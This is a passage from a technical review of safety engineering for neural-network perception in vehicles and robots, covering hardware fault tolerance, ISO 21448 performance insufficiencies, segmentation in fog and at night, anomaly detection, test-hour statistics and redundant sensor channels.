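Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned limits on activations into a structured safety argument. Its top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe when soft errors occur. Three goals support it: the system detects critical soft errors, it mitigates them, and it does not make the remaining errors more severe. For each type of fault, they write

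probability of loss = P(failure) · [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

and multiply by severity to get the risk. The formula works as an approximation when detection and mitigation both nearly always succeed. With no protection at all, it gives twice the failure probability, so nobody should use it to calculate how much a weak mechanism helps.

Geissler and colleagues placed limits on activations throughout three image classifiers that used 32-bit floating-point numbers, then flipped one bit per image. Between 98.9 and 100% of the silent errors that changed a prediction also pushed an activation past its limit. The paper summarises this as more than 99%, although the figure for weight faults in AlexNet was 98.9%.

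An excessive value can be set to the limit, a method called Ranger, or to zero, a method called Clipper. In tests that flipped one sign or exponent bit in the weights of the classifier VGG-16, 11.8% of predictions changed without protection, 8.3% with Ranger and almost none with Clipper. A corrupted weight can raise the values across a whole feature map. Ranger leaves that map filled with the highest permitted value, whereas Clipper sets it to zero. This may also partly explain why ReLUMax, which sets excessive values to zero, did better than ReLU6.

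The evidence on the severity of mistakes comes from traffic-camera images. Geissler and colleagues call a mistake critical if it misclassifies a road user as a less vulnerable one or as background, such as a pedestrian as a car. Range restriction reduced critical mistakes by at least the same proportion as mistakes overall.

To their credit, they state the assumptions behind the argument. Several are doubtful for a segmentation network in a car:

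- *The network is a classifier.* One label for a whole image can survive many small errors that would erase a pedestrian from a segmentation map. The 13% of faults that stayed critical with ReLUMax is a warning, although those faults were also harsher.
- *The limits come from suitable data.* No healthy test image exceeded them. But a clean result on 1,000 images still allows a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or one alarm every 11 seconds at 30 frames per second.
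- *The injected faults are realistic.* In the 2026 simulation of faults in GPU logic, about half of the wrong values were zeros. Zero is a normal activation, so no upper limit will catch it.
- *Numbers have eight exponent bits.* An 8-bit integer has none, so a flipped weight stays at an ordinary size and may not push any activation past its limit.
- *The system can run again or fall back on something else.* Running again doesn't help if the flipped bit is in a stored weight, unless the computer reloads the weight first.

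The argument also depends on a known soft error rate and a definition of "sufficiently safe", both of which engineers can supply for a particular car. The number format is a harder problem because many embedded networks use 8-bit weights. Applying the argument to those networks requires new evidence, which should also cover their sensitive 32-bit biases.

### Checksums

A checksum can catch a result that is wrongly zero because it tests whether results are consistent, not whether they are large. Hari and colleagues add up all the filters in a layer to make one extra filter. Because convolution only multiplies and adds, the extra filter's output at every position must equal the sum of the other filters' outputs.

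Two filters, (1, 2) and (3, −1), can be checked with an extra filter equal to their sum, (4, 1). For the input (2, 5), the two filters give 12 and 1, which add up to 13, and the extra filter also gives 8 + 5 = 13. If a fault changes the 12 to 0, the two outputs add up to 1 instead, and the mismatch reveals the error. The check would miss two errors that cancel exactly.

In a second version, Hari and colleagues also sum the inputs, so one number is enough to check the whole layer. This protects the stored input feature maps, which the extra filter alone does not. In their tests on GPUs, the checksums detected all transient errors that would otherwise have corrupted a convolution's output, and added 6 to 23% to the running time. Integer sums can be compared exactly if they have enough bits not to overflow. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition, so comparing them requires a tolerance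 that lets small errors through.

Whether a checksum can detect errors in stored parameters depends on when it is calculated. Cano-Páez and colleagues argue that checksums protect operations and are unsuitable for such errors. If the computer adds up the filters after a weight has flipped, both sides of the comparison contain the same error, so they still match. Hari and colleagues calculate the filter checksum before deployment, so a weight that flips later causes a mismatch. Engineers would also have to include the biases in the checksum.

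Convolutions make up over 90% of a typical convolutional network's computation. If faults were spread in proportion to computation, a perfect check of convolutions alone could guarantee only about 90% coverage. Activation functions, other non-linear steps and the control circuits need their own protection. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs (2021)*, which also uses checksums, assumes that the GPU's control logic is protected. The 2026 GPU simulation suggests that this assumption leaves out some of the most damaging faults.

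Even so, checksums are the strongest general method described here for checking an accelerator's arithmetic. They detect errors of any size, work with 8-bit numbers, and add far less overhead than running the network twice.

### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Selective duplication copies only the parts where faults do the most harm. Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*, triplicated the most vulnerable layers of two networks and tested them in a neutron beam. One masked 68% of faults using 45% more chip area, and the other masked 40%. This takes much less chip area than triplicating everything, but the coverage is far below what ASIL D requires.

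The 8-bit U-Net is a better candidate because it has so few sensitive parameters. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues suggest duplicating or triplicating only the biases. Outside the deepest layers, the original network has about 2,400 biases of 32 bits each. Two extra copies would add roughly 0.15 megabits, or 0.06% of the parameter memory. For the 730 biases in the pruned network, the increase would be about 2%.

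Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues propose using the upper bits of these biases, which mostly repeat the sign, to detect or correct errors. A program could check that the repeated bits agree and restore any that differ, which may add even less overhead. Since flips in those bits did most of the damage, this looks like one of the best protections a team with such a network could add for so little overhead.

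For 32-bit networks, the group edits parameters so that a single bit flip is less likely to produce NaN or an unusually large value. A weight of 1.005 has the exponent 01111111, and flipping bit 30 turns it into NaN. The tool replaces it with the largest number below 1, whose exponent is 01111110, so the same flip gives a huge but finite number. The tool also changes 0.1249 to 0.125, which changes the exponent from 01111011 to 01111100. One flip can turn the old exponent into 01111111, but the new one needs two.

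These edits take no memory or computing time, but the network has to tolerate the rounding. The group tried four settings, from cautious to aggressive. On the original network before folding, the second setting edited 5,993 parameters and left global IoU at about 94.7%. The third edited 21,544 parameters, each by no more than about 5%, and global IoU fell to 8.8%.

The edits also help less in the pruned and folded network that a vehicle would use. With bit 30 flipped in the parameters that the tool had selected, the edits cut the share of changed pixels from 7.8% to 0.7% in the original network, but only from 100% to 72% in the pruned and folded one. In the original network, they also made flips in bit 25 more harmful. An 8-bit network has no exponents to edit, so this method mainly suits systems that must keep floating-point numbers.

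### Training networks to tolerate faults

Fault-aware training corrupts some of a network's internal values so that the network learns to give the right answer despite such faults. It adds no computation once the car is driving. In Iurada and colleagues' segmentation tests, it barely changed the share of critical errors on Cityscapes but reduced it on the synthetic scenes.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues combined fault injection during training with a filter that removes NaNs, ReLU6 activations, and a new layer order that clips values before batch normalisation. Corrupting single values during training brought no benefit, while corrupting blocks worked as well as a mixture of patterns. In software fault injection on a ten-class image classifier, the combination reduced the share of faults that caused critical errors from 10.65% to 0.10%.

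In the neutron beam, the same design reduced the critical error rate by a factor of 3.5 on an older GPU. On a newer one, the factor was 1.2 without ECC and 2.7 with it. The protection itself was also exposed to radiation. On the newer GPU without ECC, the NaN filter used more unprotected registers, and harmless silent errors rose by 35%. The beam results are a better guide than simulation to performance in a vehicle, and they give reason to doubt any hundredfold improvement found in simulation.

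Training can also adapt a network to permanent memory damage. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training (2025)* trains networks for memories in which some bits are stuck at 0 or 1. Its 4-bit image classifiers tolerated up to 20% faulty bits. But the method maps each weight to the nearest value the damaged memory can hold, so it requires a list of the stuck bits. A carmaker would have to prepare a separate network for each damaged chip, and the training would not account for bits that fail once the car is in use.

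In the largest experiment of this kind, *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models, with up to about a billion parameters, on simulated faulty hardware. When the hardware detects an arithmetic error, it drops the affected block of four products, and the model learns to work despite the missing products. Beyond a certain size, larger models lost a smaller share of their capacity to the faults. Models trained without faults deteriorated quickly on the same hardware.

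That division of labour is attractive for vehicles because a dropped product is much easier to tolerate than an enormous one, but nobody has shown that it works for segmentation. McCourt and colleagues found that increasing a network's size made the relative loss worse below the critical size, and the U-Net has only 31 million parameters. Their simulation also ran normalisation and activation functions on fault-free hardware.

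Cano-Páez and colleagues leave the main network unchanged and train a small second network to detect errors from the first one's class scores. When a flipped bit causes a handwritten 5 to be classified as a 7, for example, the scores tend to differ from those for a genuine 7. In September 2026 they reported over 90% accuracy in detecting single errors for five image classifiers. They have not tried it on segmentation, where the monitor would have to check scores for every pixel. False alarms would also be a problem because real faults are rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged just 1% of healthy frames, a car with a camera running at 30 frames per second would get a false alarm about every three seconds.

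*Resilient Driving Intelligence*, a student project by Alberding at the University of Delaware, tried to repair the segmentation map itself. It looked for faulty values inside three segmentation networks and rebuilt the affected pixels from their neighbours, using lightweight operations such as median filtering. In many cases this completely restored pedestrians and traffic signs. The method should work best on thin stripes and scattered spots. If a fault has mislabelled an entire pedestrian as road, the neighbouring pixels are also labelled road, so the filter can't recover the pedestrian from them.

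## Segmentation errors on healthy hardware

Error-correcting memory, checksums and duplicate runs check whether the computer ran the network correctly. If the network labels a grey coat as asphalt, both runs produce the same wrong label and every checksum matches. Carmakers deal with such mistakes under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

### Limits, triggers and bugs

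ISO (2022) defines a performance insufficiency as a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off the system's reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, which is always present in the car, and the triggering condition is whatever about the sign in that setting caused the mistake.

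A software bug is a deviation from the design. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could also be called systematic faults, but it treats them separately because ISO 26262 deals with deviations from an intended function that is assumed to be safe.

de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, ran into a bug that could easily pass for a performance insufficiency. They converted a network that finds unknown objects to 16-bit numbers for an embedded Nvidia Jetson. The output of its attention layers, which relate distant parts of the image, then bore almost no resemblance to the correct values. The same conversion worked on a desktop GPU. The weights were good, so more training images would not have helped. The cause was an optimised routine that became unstable on the Jetson, and replacing it solved the problem. A network that has never learned to cope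 with glare has no correct version to go back to.

### From low sun to a collision

Sunlight reflected from a wet road overexposes part of the camera image (*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, 2023) and can hide lane markings completely (*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, 2026). *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving* (2018) found that segmentation performed poorly when the sun was low in front of the camera.

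Suppose a car drives towards the sun at 50 km/h after a shower, with the sun 5 degrees above the horizon. Wet asphalt acts roughly like a mirror, so a camera 1.5 metres above the road sees the reflection 5 degrees below the horizon, about 17 metres ahead. The pixels there reach maximum brightness and lose all texture. Suppose also that bright, even areas in the training images were nearly always sky, so the network labels the patch as sky.

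The software treats everything except road as an obstacle, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. Stopping within 17 metres requires decelerating at about 5.7 m/s², or 7.5 m/s² if the brakes need 0.3 seconds to act, which is close to emergency braking. The driver behind, who is also looking into the sun, runs into the car.

| Term in ISO 21448 | In this example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Low sun reflected from wet asphalt into the camera |
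| Performance insufficiency | The network cannot tell overexposed road from sky |
| Output insufficiency | A patch of road has the label "sky" |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes hard on a clear road |
| Harm | The driver behind is injured |

The reflection moves with the car and stays about 17 metres ahead, so averaging over several frames does not remove it. An engineer might add a rule that any "sky" below the horizon counts as road. That would restore the free space, but if the network also labels a pedestrian inside the glare as sky, the rule would mark the pedestrian as free road. In simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, a blind region in the car's view was one of the errors that significantly raised the odds of a collision at a junction.

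### Operating conditions and data coverage

Under ISO 21448, a team first states the operating conditions (roads, weather, light and speeds) for which it designs the car. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), the team then looks for triggering conditions within those limits, builds test scenarios around them, and sets pass-fail criteria for how the vehicle should respond.

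Covering the operating conditions with data is harder than listing them. Six kinds of weather, four of light, five of road and three speed bands make 360 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of encounters in a combination go wrong, a team needs about 300 independent recordings without an error, or 108,000 for all 360. Testing every pair of values instead might take as few as 30 combinations. But this can miss the glare in the example, which needs a low sun, a wet road and a car heading towards the sun at the same time. The list also leaves out direction of travel.

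The recordings also have to be independent. A 20-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 600 frames, but perhaps only one pedestrian in one coat, so a coverage report that gives only the number of images can make a dataset look hundreds of times larger than it is. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests whether a performance target that a lidar detector meets in one condition still holds in another. The analysis usually gave a clear answer when it counted frames, but almost never when it counted whole sequences, because there were too few sequences.

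### Fog, rain, snow, night and blur

*LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) compares segmentation networks on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds computer-generated fog to real street images. The figures are mIoU percentages.

| Network | Clear | Dense fog | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet-23s | 77.8 | 56.1 | 21.7 |
| PIDNet-L | 74.0 | 58.9 | 15.1 |
| SegFormer | 81.0 | 62.3 | 18.7 |
| Mask2Former | 83.5 | 70.8 | 12.7 |
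| DDRNet-23s with LiDSeg | 76.9 | 74.1 | 2.8 |

DDRNet scores higher than PIDNet in clear weather but lower in fog, so a team that chooses by the clear-weather score could pick the wrong network for fog.

LiDSeg adds a small second encoder. During training, this encoder also supplies the information used to rebuild the clear image from the foggy one, which pushes it towards features that survive fog. The reconstruction part is removed after training. On a Jetson at half resolution, the added encoder slows DDRNet from 350 to 205 frames per second, which is still ample. Extra size and fog training alone don't explain the gain, since a widened DDRNet with the same training reached only 57.8% in dense fog.

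At the attenuation used for "dense" fog, about 5% of an object's light still gets through 150 metres. Real fog can be much thicker, and a car whose operating conditions include such fog needs other test images.

ACDC is a set of real images taken in four difficult conditions. The best LiDSeg network, trained on ACDC's own labels, reached an mIoU of 78.6% in rain, 77.2% in snow, 74.0% in fog and 64.6% at night. Results for people were worse than these averages. On the validation images, several of the smaller LiDSeg networks reached an IoU for people of about 67 to 70% in fog, rain and snow, but only about 39 to 41% at night. Leta and colleagues explain that fog, rain and snow affect the network's feature channels in similar ways, which their method exploits, while darkness brings sensor noise and uneven artificial light.

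Scores for different conditions are hard to compare because the scenes differ as well. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a segmenter trained only on clear images scored 83.5% on ACDC's fog images and 78.6% on its clear ones. The foggy scenes must have been simpler, since fog reduces visibility. At night, the same network scored 57.8%, and 62.1% after training on all conditions. Segmentation was weakest at night in both studies, so a team short of test data should probably collect night images first.

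Motion blur increases at night because the camera needs a longer exposure. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second and the exposure lasts 20 milliseconds, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide smears across another 16 pixels. *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, recommends testing such effects with standard sets of artificially corrupted images.

### Objects the network has never seen

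A segmentation network has to assign every pixel to one of its known classes, even if the pixel shows a mattress on the motorway. Separate anomaly segmentation methods try to flag such pixels. PixOOD, the method that de Martino and colleagues adapted, divides the image into small patches and describes each one by a list of features. It compares each patch with 1,000 typical examples of every known class, then calculates how unusual the patch would be for that class. A patch gets an anomaly score of 0.99 if only 1% of genuine road patches fit "road" worse than it does and no other class fits it better.

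Benchmarks usually report average precision and FPR95. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the method flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

On Lost and Found, a set of 1,203 test images with small obstacles on the road, de Martino and colleagues reached an average precision of 87.5% and an FPR95 of 1.8%. If the road covers 700,000 pixels, that false-positive rate still produces about 12,700 false-alarm pixels per image, three times the area of the pedestrian 38 metres away.

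Those figures cover only the road region, as is usual for such benchmarks. Over the whole image, average precision fell to 0.2% and FPR95 rose to 70.5%. The method raised false alarms all over the buildings and trees, which the benchmark normally excludes but a car's camera still captures. A designer could restrict the alarm to the road, but the segmentation network would then have to identify the road correctly, including the part under the mattress.

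*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) filters alarms by location and reports an FPR95 of 2.9% on the anomaly images of SegmentMeIfYouCan, another benchmark. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) raised average precision from 46.0% to 69.5% on a version of Lost and Found, but on a third benchmark, RoadAnomaly, it reduced FPR95 only from 13.2% to 12.9%. Because results vary this much between benchmarks, a low false-alarm rate on one is weak evidence of a low rate on any particular road.

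### Foundation models after compression

Foundation models learn general visual features from huge image collections, which might help them cope with fog and unusual obstacles such as mattresses, but the largest are far too big for a car. The segmenter in *DINOv3* (2025) has an encoder with 7 billion parameters and a decoder with 927 million, and reaches 63.0% mIoU on ADE20K, a benchmark of everyday scenes. The encoder alone takes 14 gigabytes when its parameters are stored as 16-bit numbers.

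Large models trained on general data are not necessarily robust either. According to *Enhancing Self-Driving Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), the Segment Anything Model often failed to outline any object in heavily obscured images, especially in rain and snow. A version trained to focus on uncertain regions did better, with an IoU of 0.46 on images of cars in bad weather. *Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* reports performance losses of 25 to 37% in snow and 21 to 32% at night for models that segment from text prompts.

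A much smaller foundation model can be as accurate as a large one in good circumstances. PixOOD originally used the large version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. De Martino and colleagues replaced it with the small version and matched the published average precision on Lost and Found. With other changes, their pipeline reached 75 frames per second on the Jetson, 18 times the original speed.

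The 87.5% accuracy was measured on images 2,048 pixels wide, but the speed of 75 frames per second was measured on images 640 pixels wide. At 640 pixels, the pedestrian in the earlier example is about 12 pixels wide and 31 tall, which is less than one of the model's 14-pixel patches across and about two high. The group tested smaller images only on railway scenes with artificial obstacles. There, the DINOv2 version's average precision fell from 43.6% at 1,792 pixels to 39.5% at 640, while the DINOv3 version, whose patches are larger, fell from 56.8% to 10.6%. At 896 pixels, the DINOv2 version reached 46.8% and ran at 35 frames per second, above the group's target of 25, so this setup looks like the better choice for a vehicle.

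*Recti-Q* (2026) reports that models quantised after training keep their accuracy on clean images but lose a disproportionate amount of it when images are corrupted or come from a new setting. The 99.9% accuracy rule in MLPerf Automotive cannot detect this loss, because it applies only to the benchmark's own images. Teams should repeat the fog, night and unknown-object tests on the exact version of the model that goes into the car.

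### Confidence and thresholds

A monitor could slow the car whenever the network is unsure. The usual measure of confidence comes from the class scores, which a formula called softmax turns into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in class i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

If a pixel scores 8 for road, 3 for car and negligibly for every other class, softmax gives road a confidence of 99.3%. A pixel showing a mattress, which is not one of the known classes, could get the same scores. The confidences must add up to 1 over the known classes, so softmax cannot indicate that a pixel belongs to none of them.

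A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence are right. Engineers can check this on labelled images and rescale its confidence scores if the network is overconfident. Calibration describes averages, so it doesn't make individual labels safe. If a calibrated network labels 2 million pixels with 99% confidence, about 20,000 of them are wrong. Those pixels may be scattered along the edges of trees or cover five pedestrians. A network calibrated on clear images may also be miscalibrated in fog, so each condition needs its own check.

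The threshold determines which errors the monitor misses and how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose one frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, which is about 11 an hour at 30 frames per second. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of good frames raises about 10 true alarms and 108 false ones an hour. With a stricter threshold, the monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Waiting for three flagged frames in a row would also reduce false alarms, but it takes a tenth of a second.

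How often a network is confidently wrong depends on the threshold and the images. At an FPR95 threshold, the network by definition fails to flag 5% of the unknown objects' pixels. These pixels can lie along the objects' edges or make up the whole of one small object.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* considers a separate threshold for each condition, such as rain, and points out that the car must then always be able to identify which condition it is in. The paper's target also limits only the wrong detections that the system accepts, so missed objects need a second target. A lidar detector gives no confidence value for an object it misses. Segmentation has an advantage here because it gives every pixel a label and a confidence value, even when it labels a pedestrian as road.

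### 30,000 hours or 300 million

Even a good monitor leaves some errors, and someone has to show that they are rare enough. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

For 95% confidence, λT has to be about 3, the same factor as in fault-injection tests, so the test has to last three times the average interval between failures at the limit. Each failure during the test makes it longer:

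| Dangerous failures seen | Hours to show at most 1 per 10,000 hours | Hours to show at most 1 per 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 1 | 47,400 | 474 million |
| 2 | 63,000 | 630 million |

A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day cover 30,000 hours in a month, but would need more than 800 years to cover 300 million hours. A road test can therefore check Li's proposed limit of one incident per 10,000 hours, but not a rate as low as the ASIL D hardware target.

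A car that only just meets the limit will almost certainly fail the test. Even a car whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26% chance of at least one failure in the first 30,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the software and the mix of driving conditions stay the same. Strictly, hours driven before the network was retrained don't count towards testing the new version, and neither do hours on city streets if the car is being tested for motorways.

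### Shortening the test

Most driving hours contain no danger, so engineers can shorten testing by running only the dangerous encounters. A car that meets a pedestrian in its lane once every 10 hours stays within Li's limit if it misses no more than one in 1,000, and 3,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show that. At 10 seconds per encounter, the test takes a little over 8 hours. Showing a rate of no more than one miss per 100 million hours requires 30 million encounters, which 1,000 simulators running in real time could finish in three and a half days.

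Engineers can also test rare conditions more often than they occur, then weight the results to match real driving. If snow makes up 1% of driving but half of the tests, they give each snow result a weight of 1/50.

The weak point of all this is how closely the simulation matches reality. The encounters have to be as varied as real ones, the estimate of one every 10 hours has to be right, and the simulated images have to cause as many errors as real ones do. The results from Leta and colleagues give reason for doubt. One of their networks had an mIoU of 74.3% in synthetic dense fog but, without further training, only 53.4% and 52.4% on two sets of real fog images. The streets and cameras differed too, so fog does not account for the whole gap, but a safety claim based on the synthetic score would have been far too optimistic. Night is also difficult to imitate. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation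 Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) compared generated images with real ones from ACDC, and its own night images were less realistic than an older set.

Some simulations don't use images. Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulated junction crossings and inserted errors directly into the information that perception passes to the planner. This method can show the effects of missing a vehicle, but not how often a network misses one.

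Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that UN Regulation No. 185 now requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their test environments are credible. ISO/PAS 34506, published in November 2026, offers a common method for doing so, which covers the simulation's performance, development and use.

Data from cars already on the road avoid the problem of artificial images, but they can lack detail. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that made 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of conditions (a city, by day, on dry roads, at 10 to 15 metres per second), with two false alarms and two misses. If the log records only "four failures", the number of misses could be from none to four. At 95% confidence, the data would support a claim of at most one miss in about 16,700 decisions if there were no misses, but at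 most one in about 5,500 if there were four.

Salako and Muhammad show that even conservative use of such a log can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. They propose including the uncertainty about failure types in the calculation itself. The data also lack what would have happened if a monitor had not braked, and this gap is harder to close. The team has to reconstruct the outcome, often by simulation, which again raises the question of the simulation's fidelity.

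### Restricting where the car may drive

If a car can't handle a condition, its maker or a regulator can bar it from operating in that condition. ISO lists functional restrictions among the measures for reducing risk under ISO 21448.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the company's cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were blocking Interstate 280. The restriction covers the permits for both passenger service and driverless testing,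 according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Waymo says nobody was hurt and there was no collision. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, and that this was its second such halt in California that year. Rides on city streets continued. To return to the freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

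ABC News gives no technical cause. The cars may have failed to recognise the closure, or recognised it and planned a path through it anyway, so the case does not show whether segmentation failed.

The department barred the cars from whole freeways because they kept entering construction zones. A ban limited to construction zones would have been hard to apply, since a car has to recognise a zone to avoid it and that ability was in doubt, whereas it can identify a freeway from a map. A car can also anticipate low sun on wet asphalt, though not a mattress on the road, without relying on its camera. It can calculate the sun's position from the time and its own location, use a rain sensor to infer that the road is probably wet, and then slow down or take another route.

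## Independent safety channels in cars and robots

A car's segmentation network will make some mistakes even on roads that suit it, and a second channel for detecting obstacles can catch some of them. If the second channel is good enough, the network needs less integrity, and in many robots it needs almost none. The benefit depends on how often both channels fail at the same time.

### Redundancy, diversity and independence

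A system has redundancy if more than one part can perform the same function, as with two identical cameras, each with its own copy of a network. Diversity means the parts work in different ways, as a camera and a radar do. Two channels are independent if a failure of one doesn't make a failure of the other more likely.

ISO 26262 defines two kinds of dependent failure. In a common-cause failure, one event, such as a blown fuse that cuts power to the camera and the lidar, disables both channels. In a cascading failure, one part's failure causes another to fail. For example, the camera's computer might flood the car's data network with messages, so that the lidar's warning arrives too late.

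Diverse channels can still fail from a shared cause, such as mud on a windscreen that blocks both the camera and the lidar behind it. Identical channels can be independent for some faults. For example, radiation that flips a bit in one computer usually does not affect a second, identical computer.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ASIL decomposition, described in Part 9 of ISO 26262, lets engineers divide a safety requirement between independent elements and develop some of them to a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and a QM (ordinary quality management). Engineers write the original level in brackets after the new one, so each of the two B requirements is labelled "ASIL B(D)".

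Suppose a car must brake for a pedestrian in its lane. The camera and its segmentation network form one channel, and a lidar with its own software forms the other, both rated ASIL B(D). Each channel has to meet the original requirement by itself. This rules out a radar whose software discards stationary objects, because that channel would not trigger braking for someone standing still. The team also has to show that no dependent failure can defeat both channels, so it checks everything they share, including power, clocks, wiring and code libraries. The program that combines the two outputs stays at ASIL D, as do the brakes, because the split duplicates neither of them.

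Decomposition reduces the reviews, tests and other work needed to avoid systematic faults. The hardware targets stay the same, so the 10 FIT limit still applies to the whole braking function. Decomposition also doesn't justify accepting lower performance from either channel. A network developed with full ASIL B rigour can still mislabel a person's coat, and ISO 21448, which covers that mistake, has no ASILs to decompose. To rely on a second channel to catch such mistakes, the team needs figures on how often both channels miss the same person.

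### When both channels miss the same person

If each of two channels misses one person in 1,000 and the channels are independent, they both miss one person in a million. To allow for shared causes, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each channel's misses affects both. With p for the miss rate of one channel:

both miss = β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

If a tenth of the misses share a cause, this gives 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about one person in 10,000.

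| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If 10% of each channel's misses have a common cause, these account for more than 99% of the joint misses, so reducing the others would help little. A car that meets a pedestrian in its lane every 10 hours would then have a joint miss about every 100,000 hours. If the channels were fully independent, it would have one about every 10 million hours, still ten times as often as once every 100 million hours.

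These figures assume that either channel can brake the car alone, so their false alarms add up. If each channel brakes for nothing once in 1,000 hours, the car will do so about twice in that time. Requiring both channels to agree would make false braking rare, but the car would then miss a pedestrian whenever either channel did, or about one person in 500. With three independent channels and a majority vote, the car would miss about three people in a million and would also ignore most single false alarms. This design needs a third channel, and it fails in the same way if the channels share a cause of failure.

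### Two networks, or a camera and a lidar

Two networks trained on the same images are poor checks on each other, even if one is a U-Net and the other a transformer. If the dataset has few grey coats on wet asphalt, neither network has had much chance to learn to recognise them. If the labellers marked pedestrians' feet as road, both networks learned the same error.

The networks don't even need a specific flaw in common. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to segment because they are dark, distant or half hidden. Each network misses 10% of these people at random and nobody else. Each then misses one person in 1,000 overall, but both miss

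1% × 10% × 10% = 1 in 10,000

A common cause behind a tenth of the misses would give this same result. Ordinary software has a similar problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 programs that different people had written from one specification. Across a million inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

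The pedestrians who are hard to detect with lidar differ from those who are hard to detect with a camera. Lidar measures distance, so a coat that matches the colour of the road behind it has little effect on detection. Radar works in darkness and in most fog, but people reflect radio waves weakly and a simple radar gives only a coarse outline. If only a tenth of the pedestrians who are hard for the camera are also hard for the lidar, and the lidar also misses 10% of its hard cases, the two channels together miss one person in 100,000. That is a tenth of the miss rate of the two networks, but still ten times the rate expected with full independence.

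The shares in this example are invented. A real team would have to record both channels in the same encounters and count the joint misses. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than one in 100,000, it would need 300,000 encounters without a joint miss. The encounters would also have to include conditions that affect both sensors, such as heavy snow or a child hidden behind a parked van.

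Software can remove the independence that separate sensors provide. Some cars feed camera images and lidar points into a single network, which can be more accurate than using either sensor alone. But the combined system counts as only one channel in the safety argument, because a single corrupted weight can make the network miss a pedestrian whom both sensors recorded.

### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

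Robot makers use different scales from ASILs. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls in machinery, has performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 61508 has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. Both scales set bands for the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH or PFHd). The SIL bands below are for functions that work continuously or often.

| Dangerous failures per hour | In FIT | ISO 13849 | IEC 61508 |
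|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000–100,000 | PL a | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3,000–10,000 | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000–3,000 | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100–1,000 | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10–100 | PL e | SIL 3 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1–10 | – | SIL 4 |

PL d, the usual level for protecting people from robots, allows up to 100 times the ASIL D failure rate. As with ASILs, the rate covers random hardware failures, and the level also determines how carefully the maker must avoid design mistakes.

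ISO 13849 also sorts designs into categories. A Category 2 design can have a single channel that test equipment checks at intervals, so a fault between tests can leave people unprotected. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, so designs usually have two channels. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety performance* lists a collaborative robot at Category 3, PL d and SIL 2, with a hardware fault tolerance of 1, which means the safety function still works after one hardware fault.

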